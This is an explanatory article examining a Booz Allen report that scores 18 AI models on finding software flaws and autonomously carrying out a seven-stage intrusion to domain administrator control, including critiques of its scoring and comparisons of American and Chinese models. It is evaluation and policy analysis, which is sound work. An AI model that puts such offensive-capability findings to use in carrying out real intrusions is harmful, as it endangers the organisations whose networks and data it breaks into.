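# Booz Allen's 2026 test of AI models as autonomous network attackers

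## What did Booz Allen publish, and what must a reader know to follow it?

*The Offensive Frontier: AI as the Attacker* is a thirteen-page report that Booz Allen Hamilton, a US government contractor, released on 2 September 2026. It examines how far AI models can get in breaking into a computer network without human direction. The company tested 18 American and Chinese models and found that one of them, Claude Mythos, from the US developer Anthropic, could go from the first scan of a test network to full control of it on its own. It also found that defences designed to mislead an attacking AI, which it calls counter-AI, cut the attackers' success by more than 95 percent.

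These results come from separate experiments. The finding about Claude Mythos comes from the Cyber Weapon Index (CWI), a new score that averages a model's marks for finding software flaws and for progressing through an intrusion. The 95 percent figure appears in only one sentence of the recommendations. Sant-Miller describes the trials behind it in *Counter SI Defeats SI Adversaries*, a research page on the company's website. Those trials had their own time limit and measure of success. Neither text names the models that faced the decoys, so readers cannot conclude from them that deception would have stopped Claude Mythos.

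### The publisher and its interest

Booz Allen is listed on the New York Stock Exchange and mainly sells technology and expertise to the US government, especially for defence, intelligence and other national security work. Cyber security is a large part of that work. The company says it has more than 22,000 technologists, including 7,500 cyber professionals, and over 300 active cyber customers. It also has private customers, including banks, hospitals, manufacturers and retailers that it gained when it completed its purchase of Defy Security in April 2026, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*.

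On 2 September, Booz Allen (2026) announced the report, the index and a defensive product called Vellox Labs Guile together. It described them as parts of one approach, in which the index assesses the threat, counter-AI is the response, and Guile is the counter-AI product customers can buy. The company had also paired a report with products earlier in the year. CyberScoop's *Attackers are exploiting AI faster than defenders can keep up* covered that earlier report, on the speed of AI-assisted attacks, and Help Net Security's *Booz Allen’s Vellox brings AI vs. AI defense to protect critical infrastructure* presented it alongside the Vellox product line, which Guile has since joined.

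Booz Allen defined the scale, built and ran the test, decided what to publish, and sells a remedy, so how much of its method it disclosed matters more than it would for a disinterested laboratory. Security companies often publish research that points towards their own products, and a commercial motive does not make a measurement wrong. There was also no established standard to check the new scale against, as the US National Academies found no widely accepted framework for evaluating how well AI systems perform offensive or defensive cyber tasks. Booz Allen argues that existing benchmarks mostly measure what a model knows, when they should measure how far it gets in a real intrusion and how it recovers when a step fails.

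### The network and the seven stages

The target in Booz Allen's test was a typical large-office network running on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts, computers and permissions. When a receptionist logs in, for example, Active Directory checks the password and determines what the account may open, which might include the visitors' calendar but not the payroll. The accounts and machines under one such system form a domain, and the servers that do the checking are called domain controllers.

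Domain administrator control is the highest level of control over the network. A domain administrator at the accountancy firm can create accounts, reset anyone's password, grant access to any folder and change the settings on every computer in the domain. Booz Allen made this control the goal of the exercise because an intruder who gains it can do the same things.

To reach that goal from outside the network, an attacker goes through a sequence of stages that security specialists call a kill chain, a term borrowed from the military. Booz Allen uses seven stages and briefly defines each on the index's web page (Booz Allen, 2026). At the accountancy firm, they would look like this.

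1. Reconnaissance: the intruder, still outside, gathers information about the firm's network and the machines on it.
2. Initial access: the intruder gets into the network at one point, for instance the receptionist's computer.
3. Foothold: the intruder makes that presence stable, so that it outlasts the moment of entry.
4. Credential access: the intruder obtains usernames, passwords or other proofs of identity that belong to the firm's staff.
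5. Privilege escalation: the intruder gains permissions on a system that the receptionist never had.
6. Lateral movement: the intruder passes from the receptionist's computer to other machines, such as the server that holds clients' tax records.
7. Objective: the intruder achieves what the attack was for, which in Booz Allen's test means domain administrator control.

The stages describe how much access an intruder has, and an intruder can do damage before reaching the last one. For example, someone who has reached the tax records at the sixth stage can already steal them. Booz Allen similarly warns against treating the completed chain as the threshold of danger, because a model that can carry out only part of an intrusion still reduces the time and expertise a human attacker needs.

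Booz Allen ran the exercise in two forms. In the credentialed test, the model started with a stolen login. In the uncredentialed test, it started outside with no access and had to find its own way in. A claim that a model "reached the objective" means more in the uncredentialed test, but the report's summary passages do not always specify which test they refer to.

### Flaws, models and the software around them

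Half of the index measures how well a model finds flaws in software. The most prized kind is a zero-day, a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so called because they have had zero days to do so. Since no repair exists yet, even a defender who has installed every available update is exposed. An intruder does not need a zero-day to get through a network, since many organisations leave older, well-known weaknesses in place. A model might be good at moving through a badly kept network but poor at finding new flaws, or the reverse, so it makes sense to measure the two abilities separately, as Booz Allen does.

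The models differ in who controls them. A large language model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers set during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests, which allows the developer to watch for misuse, refuse a task or close an account. Other developers release open-weight models, whose files anybody can download and run on their own hardware, where the developer cannot see what the user does with them. The 18 models in the test include both kinds. The division does not follow national lines exactly, as the American chipmaker Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, two of which are on Booz Allen's list. Much of the report's policy argument depends on open-weight models. Booz Allen reasons that US regulators can govern American companies' services but have little control over a foreign model, or over one that is already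 on an attacker's own machines.

A language model only produces text. For it to act on a network, other software must pass that text to a computer as a command and return the result. A harness is a fuller version of this software that also gives the model tools, a memory of what it has tried and feedback on each attempt, and keeps it working on the task. Booz Allen did not give the models a harness in the index tests. Each model controlled an attacking computer directly, one command at a time, without a set of tools to choose from. The company wanted to measure the model's ability separately from the quality of the harness, though it also holds that the real danger lies in the two combined.

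### Assistance and autonomy

In the report's headline claim, "autonomous" means that the AI, rather than a human hacker, decides what to do next. Booz Allen describes this as a shift from AI "assisting hackers" to AI as the "cyber operator itself".

A person trying to break into the accountancy firm could ask a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar system or write a piece of code. The person would still have to judge the reply, try it and work out the next move. The AI may save hours, but the intrusion stops whenever the person is stuck. Even someone who knows nothing about networks could instead give an AI system the goal and a computer to work from. The system issues a command, reads the output and chooses the next command, dropping approaches that fail, until it succeeds or has nothing left to try.

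RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests how much this changes. It reports on experiments in which people attempted "capture the flag" exercises, puzzles in which the player must break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Given eight hours and help from the leading chatbots of August 2025, both novices and technically trained people found the harder puzzles very difficult. People without cyber expertise can now solve all of them by handing the work to an AI agent, a system that can take actions as well as answer questions. The puzzles are much simpler than company networks, and the agents also use newer models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of autonomy. But it shows why testing only a chatbot's explanations might miss what an agent can do.

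Two weaker claims sound like Booz Allen's. One is that attackers use AI at every stage of an intrusion. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack*, reported in July that researchers had found AI being used to identify flaws, generate commands and carry out parts of intrusions. The claim that attackers use AI at every stage could be true even if each attacker used it for only one stage and did the rest by hand. Booz Allen's claim about Claude Mythos is that a single system went through all the stages in one run, building each step on what it had found in the one before.

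Booz Allen's opening pages describe current attacks as ones in which AI does most of the work and humans intervene "only at critical decision points". Such an operation falls between a chatbot and a fully autonomous agent, and the descriptions are easy to confuse. In the index tests, people chose the target, set the goal and supplied the attacking machine, but nobody stepped in during the attack. The tests were therefore autonomous in how the AI carried out the attack, while humans decided its purpose.

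The field's usual vocabulary does not capture this distinction well. Security teams classify attacks with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that intruders use. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic sorted a year of real AI misuse into the catalogue's categories. It found that all 13,873 observations of malicious activity fitted somewhere, but that the catalogue had no entry for an AI that coordinates the whole chain of an attack, changes course as it goes and acts without a human. These behaviours set the most dangerous attackers apart. An intrusion by a single unattended program can therefore be recorded under the same techniques as one by a team of specialists, and look identical in the catalogue.

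### What Booz Allen set out to answer

The report opens with three questions:

1. What can American and Chinese models currently do in offensive cyber operations?
2. How long will it be before the rest of the world's models can carry out the full kill chain?
3. How can the United States use AI agents to gain and keep "overmatch", a military term for decisive superiority, in both attack and defence?

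Booz Allen writes that it tested the 18 models "to find out", but the tests directly measure only present ability. A single round of scores gives no rate of improvement, so the claim that most models would get there within six months is the company's judgement. The question about overmatch is one of policy. Booz Allen worded it on the assumption that the United States should pursue superiority in attack as well as in defence, and someone could accept every score in the index and still reject that aim.

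### Two editions and a change of vocabulary

Booz Allen published *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) on 2 September and issued a second edition on 9 September with results for newly released models. According to its cover note, the second edition leaves the original text unchanged and adds an addendum, from page 14 onwards, that supersedes the first rankings where noted. Both editions therefore still include the statement that only one of 18 models can complete the kill chain, which describes the first round of tests. The index has since moved to its own web page, which Booz Allen updated again on 28 October, so any ranking from it needs a date.

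The later pages also use a different name for the technology. The report uses "AI", but the index page has "Super Intelligence (SI), previously referred to as Artificial Intelligence (AI)", and the heading of Sant-Miller's article has "counter SI", although the web page's title still has "counter AI". The likely reason is an executive order that President Trump signed to replace the older term, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September. According to *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' EO, Industry Accord* (Edwards, 2026), the order requires federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in official communications, and for now the phrase covers exactly the technologies that US law defines as artificial intelligence. The order is directed at agencies rather than their suppliers, but those agencies are Booz Allen's main customers.

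Superintelligence typically refers to a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, as Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Booz Allen's "SI models", by contrast, are language models of the same kind that it called AI in September, and some of them scored close to zero.

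## How does the Cyber Weapon Index score a model?

The Cyber Weapon Index is the average of two scores, both of which appear to run from 0 to 100. The Vulnerability Research Score (VRS) covers finding flaws in software, and the Kill Chain Attainment Score (KCAS) covers getting through a network:

CWI = (VRS + KCAS) / 2

Claude Mythos has a VRS of 74 and a KCAS of 86, so its CWI is (74 + 86) / 2 = 80. A few of the printed CWIs differ by half a point from the average of the two printed scores. Nemotron-Ultra's scores of 29 and 36 average 32.5, but Booz Allen lists its CWI as 33. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores of 13 and 34 average 23.5, but its CWI is listed as 23. Booz Allen probably averaged the exact scores and rounded afterwards.

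Because the CWI is an average, very different models can get the same score. Muse Spark 1.1, from the US company Meta, has a VRS of 20 and a KCAS of 56. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 38 for both. Both models have a CWI of 38, but Muse Spark ranks second of the 18 models on KCAS and ninth on VRS, while Kimi ranks eighth on KCAS and fourth on VRS. An organisation with a poorly maintained network has more reason to worry about Muse Spark, and a company that sells software might worry more about Kimi.

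Equal weighting also caps a model's score at 50 if it takes over the network every time but finds no software flaws. Eight of the 18 models have a VRS of zero, so their CWI is half their KCAS. Booz Allen gives no argument for weighting the halves equally. One could object that the two abilities reinforce each other, since an intruder who can find new flaws can advance even where the defenders have repaired all the old ones. An average instead treats a point of one ability as a substitute for a point of the other.

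### Finding flaws in compiled software

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into machine instructions. This removes most of the names and comments that explain the code. For the VRS, the models received only the compiled version, which is usually all an outsider has of a commercial product.

There were two tests. In the easier one, the model examined a small program in which Booz Allen had planted a flaw, an exercise the company considers typical of conventional cyber benchmarks. In the harder one, it examined a large, real-world software library (code that other programs reuse) and had to work through a great deal of low-level machine code to find a subtle flaw that nobody had planted.

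Booz Allen calls this second flaw "previously unseen", and its summary of the index refers to zero-days. But a later chart in the report labels the results "Real-CVE VR". CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that numbers known flaws. A flaw in the catalogue is no longer a zero-day, so the descriptions conflict, unless Booz Allen meant that the models had not seen the flaw, perhaps because its entry appeared after their training. This affects what the test measures, because a model that had read about the flaw during training might recognise it without being able to discover a new one.

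Booz Allen's account of the harder test suggests that the company had a known answer to compare with the models' answers by the time it wrote up the results. The account describes the flaw's "core trap" and reports that one model analysed the right component but then dismissed it as safe. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, a newsletter article for security professionals, instead took the test to be a search for flaws that Booz Allen itself did not know about.

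It is less clear how the two tests produce a single score. Booz Allen says American, Chinese, open and closed models "all scored near ceiling" on the planted flaw. Only Anthropic's frontier models identified the real flaw. If both statements cover every model tested, the 15 models from other developers should have nearly the same VRS, because they did about equally well on the easy test and all failed the hard one. But their scores range from 0 to 43. Perhaps Booz Allen gave partial credit for analysing the library, or perhaps only some of the models got near-perfect results on the planted flaw.

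In the same passage, Booz Allen writes that each of nine frontier models scored zero on the real flaw, and then that Anthropic's models found it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* points out this discrepancy and suggests that the zero reflects how the models were scored rather than the result of every attempt. The nine could also all have come from companies other than Anthropic, but Booz Allen does not name them.

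It is also unclear whether the VRS rewards models for more than finding a flaw. Booz Allen labels this half of the index "creation" and says the index measures whether models can create new capabilities, but it defines the VRS in terms of discovery. Claude Mythos was the only model that understood the real flaw well enough to exploit it, but Booz Allen does not say whether this earned it extra marks.

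### Getting through the network

Booz Allen awarded KCAS points for a model's progress through the seven stages of the kill chain. To get a high score, a model must make progress both with a stolen login and without one.

Each model worked one command at a time without a harness, so it had to decide for itself which programs to run and keep track of what it had tried. All the models had the same objectives and test conditions. Booz Allen repeated each test with each model because a language model can respond differently to the same instructions, so a single run might be unusually lucky or unlucky.

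Identical conditions may still suit some models better than others, since a developer may have trained its model to work through a particular set of tools. Some minimal software must also have passed the commands to the machine and returned the results. Booz Allen does not say how much of the earlier output a model could still see as it worked, which could matter a great deal in a long intrusion.

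Sanabria finds the design reasonable. He notes that most companies attackers compromise run Microsoft networks with few internal barriers, much like the one in the test, although attackers do not usually want domain administrator control for its own sake. He also likes the design's simplicity, because real attacks tend to be simpler than the puzzles in many security benchmarks.

A model might also make no progress because it refuses to try. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), the web page that now carries the rankings, uses an asterisk to mark models that would not carry out attacks without special authorisation from their providers. The page does not explain how Booz Allen scores a refusal. If a refusal counts as zero, a capable model with strict safeguards could have the same KCAS as a model that tried and failed.

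### Scoring from logs

A language model's report on its work can sound just as confident when the model has failed as when it has succeeded. The model might misread an error message and report that it controls the accountancy firm's domain, or give a password that it made up. If Booz Allen had scored the models on their own reports, the scores would partly have measured how readily the models claimed success.

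Booz Allen checked what each model had done against several records: network traffic, the security logs of individual machines, data from the domain controllers, alerts from intrusion-detection sensors and the transcript of the attack. If a model claims to have made itself an administrator, the domain controller should have a record of the change, and the transcript should show the command that caused it. The records would also reveal a success that the model failed to notice. This is one of the strongest parts of the method because it ties a score to events on the network that somebody else could in principle check.

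Booz Allen describes the results as "independently verified", apparently meaning that it checked them itself rather than relying on the models' claims. It does not name an outside organisation that checked them.

The logs are also much better evidence for the KCAS than for the VRS. An intruder who moves between computers leaves traces on the network, but a model that finds a flaw in compiled software may produce only a written description. A person or another program then has to decide whether the description is right, or test whether the flaw can be exploited. Booz Allen says all its scoring is based on observed actions and data from a live environment, but it doesn't explain how it scored the vulnerability research.

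### What earns full marks?

The ranking table has a column for what each model achieved, which gives one of the stages of the kill chain. It would be natural to assume that a model that got further has a higher KCAS, but that is not the case:

| Model | What it achieved | KCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Credential access | 50 |
| GLM-5.2 | Objective | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Lateral movement | 34 |
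| Qwen3.5-397B | Credential access | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Initial access | 34 |

GLM-5.2 reached the final stage but scored lower than Claude Opus 4.8, which stopped three stages earlier. This is probably because the ranking table lists the furthest stage a model reached in any run, while the KCAS reflects all its runs. GLM-5.2 may have taken over the network once and done badly in its other runs, while Opus 4.8 may have reached the middle stages consistently. A separate chart, which covers only the test without a login, distinguishes between stages that a model reaches "reliably" and "occasionally", but Booz Allen does not define either word. The chart also has no column for the foothold stage, which the ranking table lists as Nemotron-Ultra's achievement.

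From that chart, Sanabria inferred that a model must achieve domain administrator control reliably to get full marks. Even that appears not to be enough, judging by the best models' scores. Booz Allen calls Claude Mythos "100% capable" of completing the kill chain, yet its KCAS is 86. At first, a lower score on the harder test, in which Mythos had no stolen login, could have explained this. Booz Allen reported that Mythos succeeded in every attempt with a login, but said only that it succeeded without one. Scores of 100 with the login and 72 without it, for example, would average 86.

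The October update rules that out as a general explanation. Claude Opus 5, a newer model from Anthropic, took full control of the network in every attempt in both tests. Booz Allen still gives 86 as the highest KCAS of any American model, so Opus 5 scored 86 at most. Full marks must therefore depend on something besides taking over the network every time. Booz Allen might deduct points for slow progress, setting off alarms or skipping a stage, but it has not described any such rule.

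Either the seven stages are worth different amounts, or a model's KCAS and the label for the furthest stage it reached do not cover the same runs. If the stages were worth equal points and both measures covered the same runs, a model that got no further than initial access, the second stage, could score at most 29. Three models with that label have a KCAS of 31 or 34. If the stages are worth equal points, completing six of them would give a score of 85.7, so the two models that scored 86 might have reached the objective while missing one stage, such as the foothold.

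### Missing details

Neither the original report nor the October page gives:

- the number of times each model attempted each test
- the points for each stage of the kill chain
- the weight of the easy and hard tests within each score
- the limits on time and on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes
- the cost of the runs
- error bars, or any other measure of how much the results varied.

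Success "in every attempt" is stronger evidence of reliability when there are more attempts. If attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of only 37 percent would still succeed three times out of three about 5 percent of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so a perfect record over three attempts would be weak evidence. To have the same 5 percent chance of a perfect record, a model would need a true success rate of 74 percent over ten attempts and about 90 percent over 30. Small gaps in the ranking are also hard to interpret. Muse Spark, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 are within two points of each other, and another round of the same tests could conceivably reorder them.

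Other testers do publish such details. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports ten runs of an earlier version of Mythos on a simulated company network. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, and the model completed the whole attack in three of them. A chart also shows the best and worst runs at each level of token use. If the institute had reported only that the model reached the end, readers could not have told whether it did so three times or ten.

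The token limit can affect the score as well as the cost. The institute found that models kept making progress as it gave them more tokens, and that Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit. Two laboratories could therefore give the same model quite different scores on the same network by stopping it at different points. Booz Allen does specify a limit in its separate research on deception, which Sant-Miller gives as two hours per attacker.

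Booz Allen's ranking makes it easy to confuse whether a model can complete an attack at all with how often it succeeds. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-6 Astra with its developer, OpenAI, reports the two separately in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model succeeded at least once in nine of ten long attack scenarios, which shows what an attacker might manage by trying repeatedly. Its average success rate across the ten was 59 percent, which is what to expect from a single attempt.

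Sanabria mainly objects that the cost is missing. He argues that if an intrusion cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing, many criminals would stick with cheaper methods, at least until open-weight models could do the same work reliably. Booz Allen itself recommends that developers of frontier models disclose the cost and computing power needed for serious cyber tasks. It also wants a national testing programme to track how reliably models perform.

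### The case against older benchmarks

Booz Allen objects that existing benchmarks mostly test knowledge. A model may be able to explain what privilege escalation is and still fail to achieve it on an unfamiliar computer. A wrong answer in a quiz does not affect the next question, but a mistake at the second stage of an intrusion can make the fourth impossible unless the model notices and finds another way. Booz Allen adds that a benchmark should show whether models can create something new when known methods stop working.

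Booz Allen also wants the scores to serve as an early warning. If a model regularly reaches lateral movement, defenders can see which steps it still has to master before it can take over a network. They can't learn this from a score of 80 percent on a knowledge test.

Booz Allen's results offer some support for this. The nearly perfect scores on the planted flaw would have suggested that models of all kinds were excellent at vulnerability research, but the results on the real flaw showed that most were not. A test that almost every model passes also cannot show which models are improving. But finding a planted flaw is a practical task too. The comparison shows that an easy, artificial exercise can overstate a model's ability, which is a different point from the one about knowledge and action.

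The criticism was too broad as a description of the field in September 2026. The AI Security Institute began in 2023 by questioning models in a chat, then moved to practical puzzles and later to whole networks. Its April evaluation included a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. Irregular's tests include multi-stage operations in which a model must plan, adapt and recover from failures. Some of its other tests use current software and hardware with no planted flaws.

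Booz Allen's index does cover a wider range of models. Booz Allen ran one set of tests on 18 American and Chinese models, including open-weight ones, while the institute's published comparison on its company network covers nine, all from Anthropic or OpenAI. But the index also tests models without the tools and harness that an attacker would add, a weakness Booz Allen finds in older benchmarks.

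## What did the 18 models achieve?

Claude Mythos scored 80 on the index, and none of the other 17 models scored more than 49. The ranking that Booz Allen published on 2 September covers nine American and nine Chinese models:

| Rank | Model | Country | VRS | KCAS | Furthest stage | CWI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Mythos | US | 74 | 86 | Objective | 80 |
| 2 | Grok-4.5 | US | 43 | 55 | Objective | 49 |
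| 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | US | 39 | 53 | Lateral movement | 46 |
| 4 | Muse Spark 1.1 | US | 20 | 56 | Objective | 38 |
| 5 | Kimi K3 | China | 38 | 38 | Lateral movement | 38 |
| 6 | GLM-5.2 | China | 27 | 47 | Objective | 37 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 22 | 50 | Credential access | 36 |
| 8 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | US | 23 | 45 | Lateral movement | 34 |
| 9 | Nemotron-Ultra | US | 29 | 36 | Foothold | 33 |
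| 10 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | China | 13 | 34 | Lateral movement | 23 |
| 11 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | China | 0 | 34 | Initial access | 17 |
| 12 | Qwen3.5-397B | China | 0 | 34 | Credential access | 17 |
| 13 | MiniMax-M3 | China | 0 | 31 | Initial access | 15 |
| 14 | Nemotron-Super | US | 0 | 31 | Initial access | 15 |
| 15 | Claude Sonnet 5 | US | 0 | 27 | Initial access | 13 |
| 16 | GLM-4.5-Air | China | 0 | 22 | Initial access | 11 |
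| 17 | Qwen3.6-35B | China | 0 | 19 | Initial access | 9 |
| 18 | Qwen3-Coder | China | 0 | 9 | n/a | 4 |

Mythos leads Grok-4.5, from Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, by 31 points, about the same as the gap between Grok-4.5 and the models in eleventh and twelfth place. In the two halves of the index, Mythos scored 31 points more than the next-best model for finding flaws and 30 more for the intrusion. Scores fall gradually from 49 in second place to 33 in ninth, then drop to 23 and 17. No model below tenth place earned any points for vulnerability research.

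The same nine models take the top nine places on VRS, KCAS and CWI. The equal weighting of the two halves therefore affects their order but not which models make the top nine.

A model's developer was a poor predictor of its score. Anthropic's three models came first, seventh and fifteenth. Specialised training did not guarantee a good result either. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI tuned for security work, finished 12 points behind the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, and Qwen3-Coder, which the Chinese company Alibaba built for programming, came last.

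### Claude Mythos with and without a login

When Mythos started with a stolen login, it gained administrator control of the network in every attempt. Booz Allen says the model worked out how to get higher permissions from what it found inside the network, instead of following a preset plan. This adaptability matters for the claim of autonomy, because a simple program with a fixed list of steps could also succeed every time on a network that suited it. Booz Allen does not describe any individual run, so its summary is the only public evidence of how Mythos adapted.

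Booz Allen writes that in the harder test, where the models had no login, Mythos "succeeded again where all other models failed". The company also reports that roughly two-thirds of the models reliably got into the network from outside, so "failed" must mean that the other models did not take control of it.

### One model or four?

Booz Allen writes in the same paragraph that only one of the 18 models can execute the full kill chain and that four "reached full domain access and control". The four are Claude Mythos, Grok-4.5, Muse Spark 1.1 and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Sanabria found a similar apparent discrepancy in the 9 September ranking, where he counted five models that reached the objective, although according to the text only two fully passed the test.

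Both statements can be true if they are based on different standards. A model apparently counts among the four if it took over the network at least once, in either form of the test. It counts as able to execute the full kill chain only if it can do so reliably, including when it starts outside the network with no login. Only Mythos met that standard in the first round.

It is less clear whether the other three needed a login to reach the objective. If every model except Mythos failed the test that began without a login, they must have taken control only when they started with one. But Sanabria reads the 9 September version of Booz Allen's chart for that test as showing that three models, including GLM-5.2, occasionally completed the whole attack. On his reading, "failed" means only that these models could not do it reliably.

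If a model needs a stolen login, a company can do a lot to stop it by protecting its staff's accounts. That would help less against a model that sometimes breaks in without a stolen login.

Occasional success can be enough for an attacker with many targets. If a model took over a network like this one in one attempt out of five, an attacker who tried it on ten such networks would have an 89 percent chance of taking over at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89), assuming the attempts were independent. Booz Allen does not publish success rates, so the one in five is only an illustration. A criminal who does not care which company pays the ransom can tolerate many failures, but a spy who wants one ministry's files has more to lose from each failed attempt, because it might alert the defenders.

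The scores suggest that Grok-4.5, Muse Spark and GLM-5.2 did not succeed often. Their KCAS scores were 55, 56 and 47, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53 without ever getting beyond lateral movement.

### How far the others got

Four more models reached lateral movement: GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3, GPT-5.5-Cyber and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5-397B got as far as credential access, Nemotron-Ultra established a foothold, and six models stopped at initial access. Only Qwen3-Coder did not get in. It still has a KCAS of 9, perhaps for reconnaissance, although the table lists no stage for the model.

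No model stopped at privilege escalation, the fifth stage. Every model that got past credential access went on to other machines. With so few models, this could be chance, or it could mean that gaining higher permissions was the hard step on this network and moving between machines afterwards was fairly easy.

The statement that all but one of the models "autonomously penetrated the network" seems to count any success, even in runs that began with a stolen login. About two-thirds of the models, or 12 of the 18, reliably got in without a login. About five others either needed the login or got in without it only some of the time. The two-thirds figure is still high, and it is more useful to a company that wants to know how exposed it is to an outsider.

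Booz Allen also writes that most models "stalled just short of full takeover" when they worked alone. The table does not support this. Of the 14 models that never took control, only four reached the stage immediately before it. Eight got no further than a foothold, with at least four of the seven stages still ahead. The description fits the upper half of the ranking much better than the lower half. The company goes on to argue that the remaining gap may be a problem of engineering rather than of the models' ability, which is easier to accept for a model one stage short of control than for one with only a foothold.

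### The planted flaw and the real one

Based on its vulnerability tests, Booz Allen called finding real flaws "a major dividing line" between models. Models of every kind did almost perfectly on the planted flaw, but only Anthropic's models identified the real one.

The eight VRS scores of zero make these findings even harder to reconcile with the table. One possible explanation is that the planted flaw earned no points, so a model could do almost perfectly on it and still score zero. The whole score would then depend on the real flaw, and Grok-4.5's 43 points would have to be partial credit on a test it failed. The other is that the claim about the planted flaw excludes at least the eight models that scored zero. Booz Allen does not say which explanation is right or name the nine frontier models that scored zero on the real flaw.

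Claude Opus 4.8's VRS of 22 is also hard to reconcile with Booz Allen's account. Booz Allen writes that Anthropic "models", in the plural, identified the real flaw. The table lists three Anthropic models, and one of them, Sonnet 5, has a VRS of zero, so Opus 4.8 would seem to be the second model that found the flaw. Yet six models from other companies scored higher than Opus 4.8, though by this account they all missed it. That would be strange if a higher score means, as Booz Allen says, that a model "finds more and harder vulnerabilities". Booz Allen may have tested another Anthropic model that it left out of the table. It refers to "Claude Mythos-5" in this passage and to "Claude Mythos" elsewhere, so the second model could be a different version of Mythos.

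None of this casts much doubt on Mythos's own result. Its VRS of 74 is by far the highest, which fits the statement that only Mythos exploited the real flaw. Mythos also found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities outside this test in May, according to The Next Web.

Booz Allen infers from the harder test that models' ability to attack real software still lags behind their benchmark results, and that this gives defenders time to prepare. This wider conclusion is less well supported, because the company describes only one real flaw in one library, and another flaw might have suited another model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is cautious even with a much larger set of 41 tasks. It warns that its estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability is less certain than its estimates for other models because those tasks all come from a single benchmark.

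### American and Chinese models

Booz Allen writes that its testing shows "no substantial differentiation between U.S. and Chinese models". Three pages later it writes that "leading Chinese models still trailed the frontier". The averages from its table support the second statement:

| Average | Nine US models | Eight US models without Mythos | Nine Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRS | 28 | 22 | 9 |
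| KCAS | 49 | 44 | 30 |
| CWI | 38 | 33 | 19 |

The American models' average CWI is twice that of the Chinese models, and Mythos accounts for only part of the difference. The American model has the higher CWI in 62 of the 81 possible pairs of one American and one Chinese model, the Chinese model has the higher CWI in 17, and two pairs are tied.

This gap remains if one counts only the best model from each of the five American and five Chinese developers. The American models then average 49 and the Chinese ones 26. Even with Claude Opus 4.8 in place of Mythos, the American average is 40. Counting all nine models from each country could have exaggerated the gap, because the Chinese list includes some minor entries, such as GLM-4.5-Air, an older relative of GLM-5.2.

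The difference is greatest in vulnerability research, where six of the nine Chinese models scored zero, compared with two of the American ones. Booz Allen writes on the index's current web page that vulnerability discovery "remains a clear U.S. advantage in these tests".

The claim of "no substantial differentiation" is easier to defend if it refers to how far the models got through the network:

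| Furthest stage | US models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 3 | 1 |
| Lateral movement | 2 | 2 |
| Credential access | 1 | 1 |
| Foothold | 1 | 0 |
| Initial access | 2 | 4 |
| None listed | 0 | 1 |

Six American and four Chinese models reached credential access or beyond. Scores differ more within some companies than between the two countries. The American and Chinese averages are 19 points apart, while Anthropic's best and worst models are 67 points apart and Z.ai's two models are 26 apart. Defenders can therefore infer fairly little about what a model can do from its country of origin alone.

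Some of the gap between American and Chinese models may also be due more to open weights than to country. At least the three highest-ranked Chinese models are open-weight. Nvidia's two open-weight American models have an average CWI of 24, which is closer to the Chinese average of 19 than to the average of 42 for the other seven American models. Two models are too few to settle the matter, but their scores show why the table cannot separate the effect of country from the effect of releasing the weights.

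The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two of the Chinese models in Booz Allen's table, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, performed about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, open models had lagged by six to ten months.

The size of the lag depended on the kind of test. On 70 short tasks that each required a specific skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On long attacks against simulated networks, it matched only the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it used fewer networks. It also cautions that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps it saw in the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

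Booz Allen's ranking puts GLM-5.2 one point above Claude Opus 4.8, which was released later than either of the Claude models that AISI found comparable to GLM-5.2. One point means little on this scale, but AISI's evidence suggested that GLM-5.2 would be clearly behind.

British and American government testers also jointly evaluated Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that tests how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model was far behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2. Booz Allen's vulnerability scores put the models in the same order, with 74 for Mythos, 38 for Kimi K3 and 27 for GLM-5.2. But GLM-5.2 beat Kimi K3 by 47 to 38 in the network intrusion, so which of the two Chinese models is stronger depends on the kind of attack.

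## How much do supporting software and safeguards change the result?

The ranking scores models working alone. Booz Allen also tested weaker models with a harness, and it reports that with one, "Claude Sonnet rivaled Claude Mythos' performance". Claude Sonnet 5, the only Sonnet in the table, came fifteenth of 18 when working alone, with a CWI of 13.

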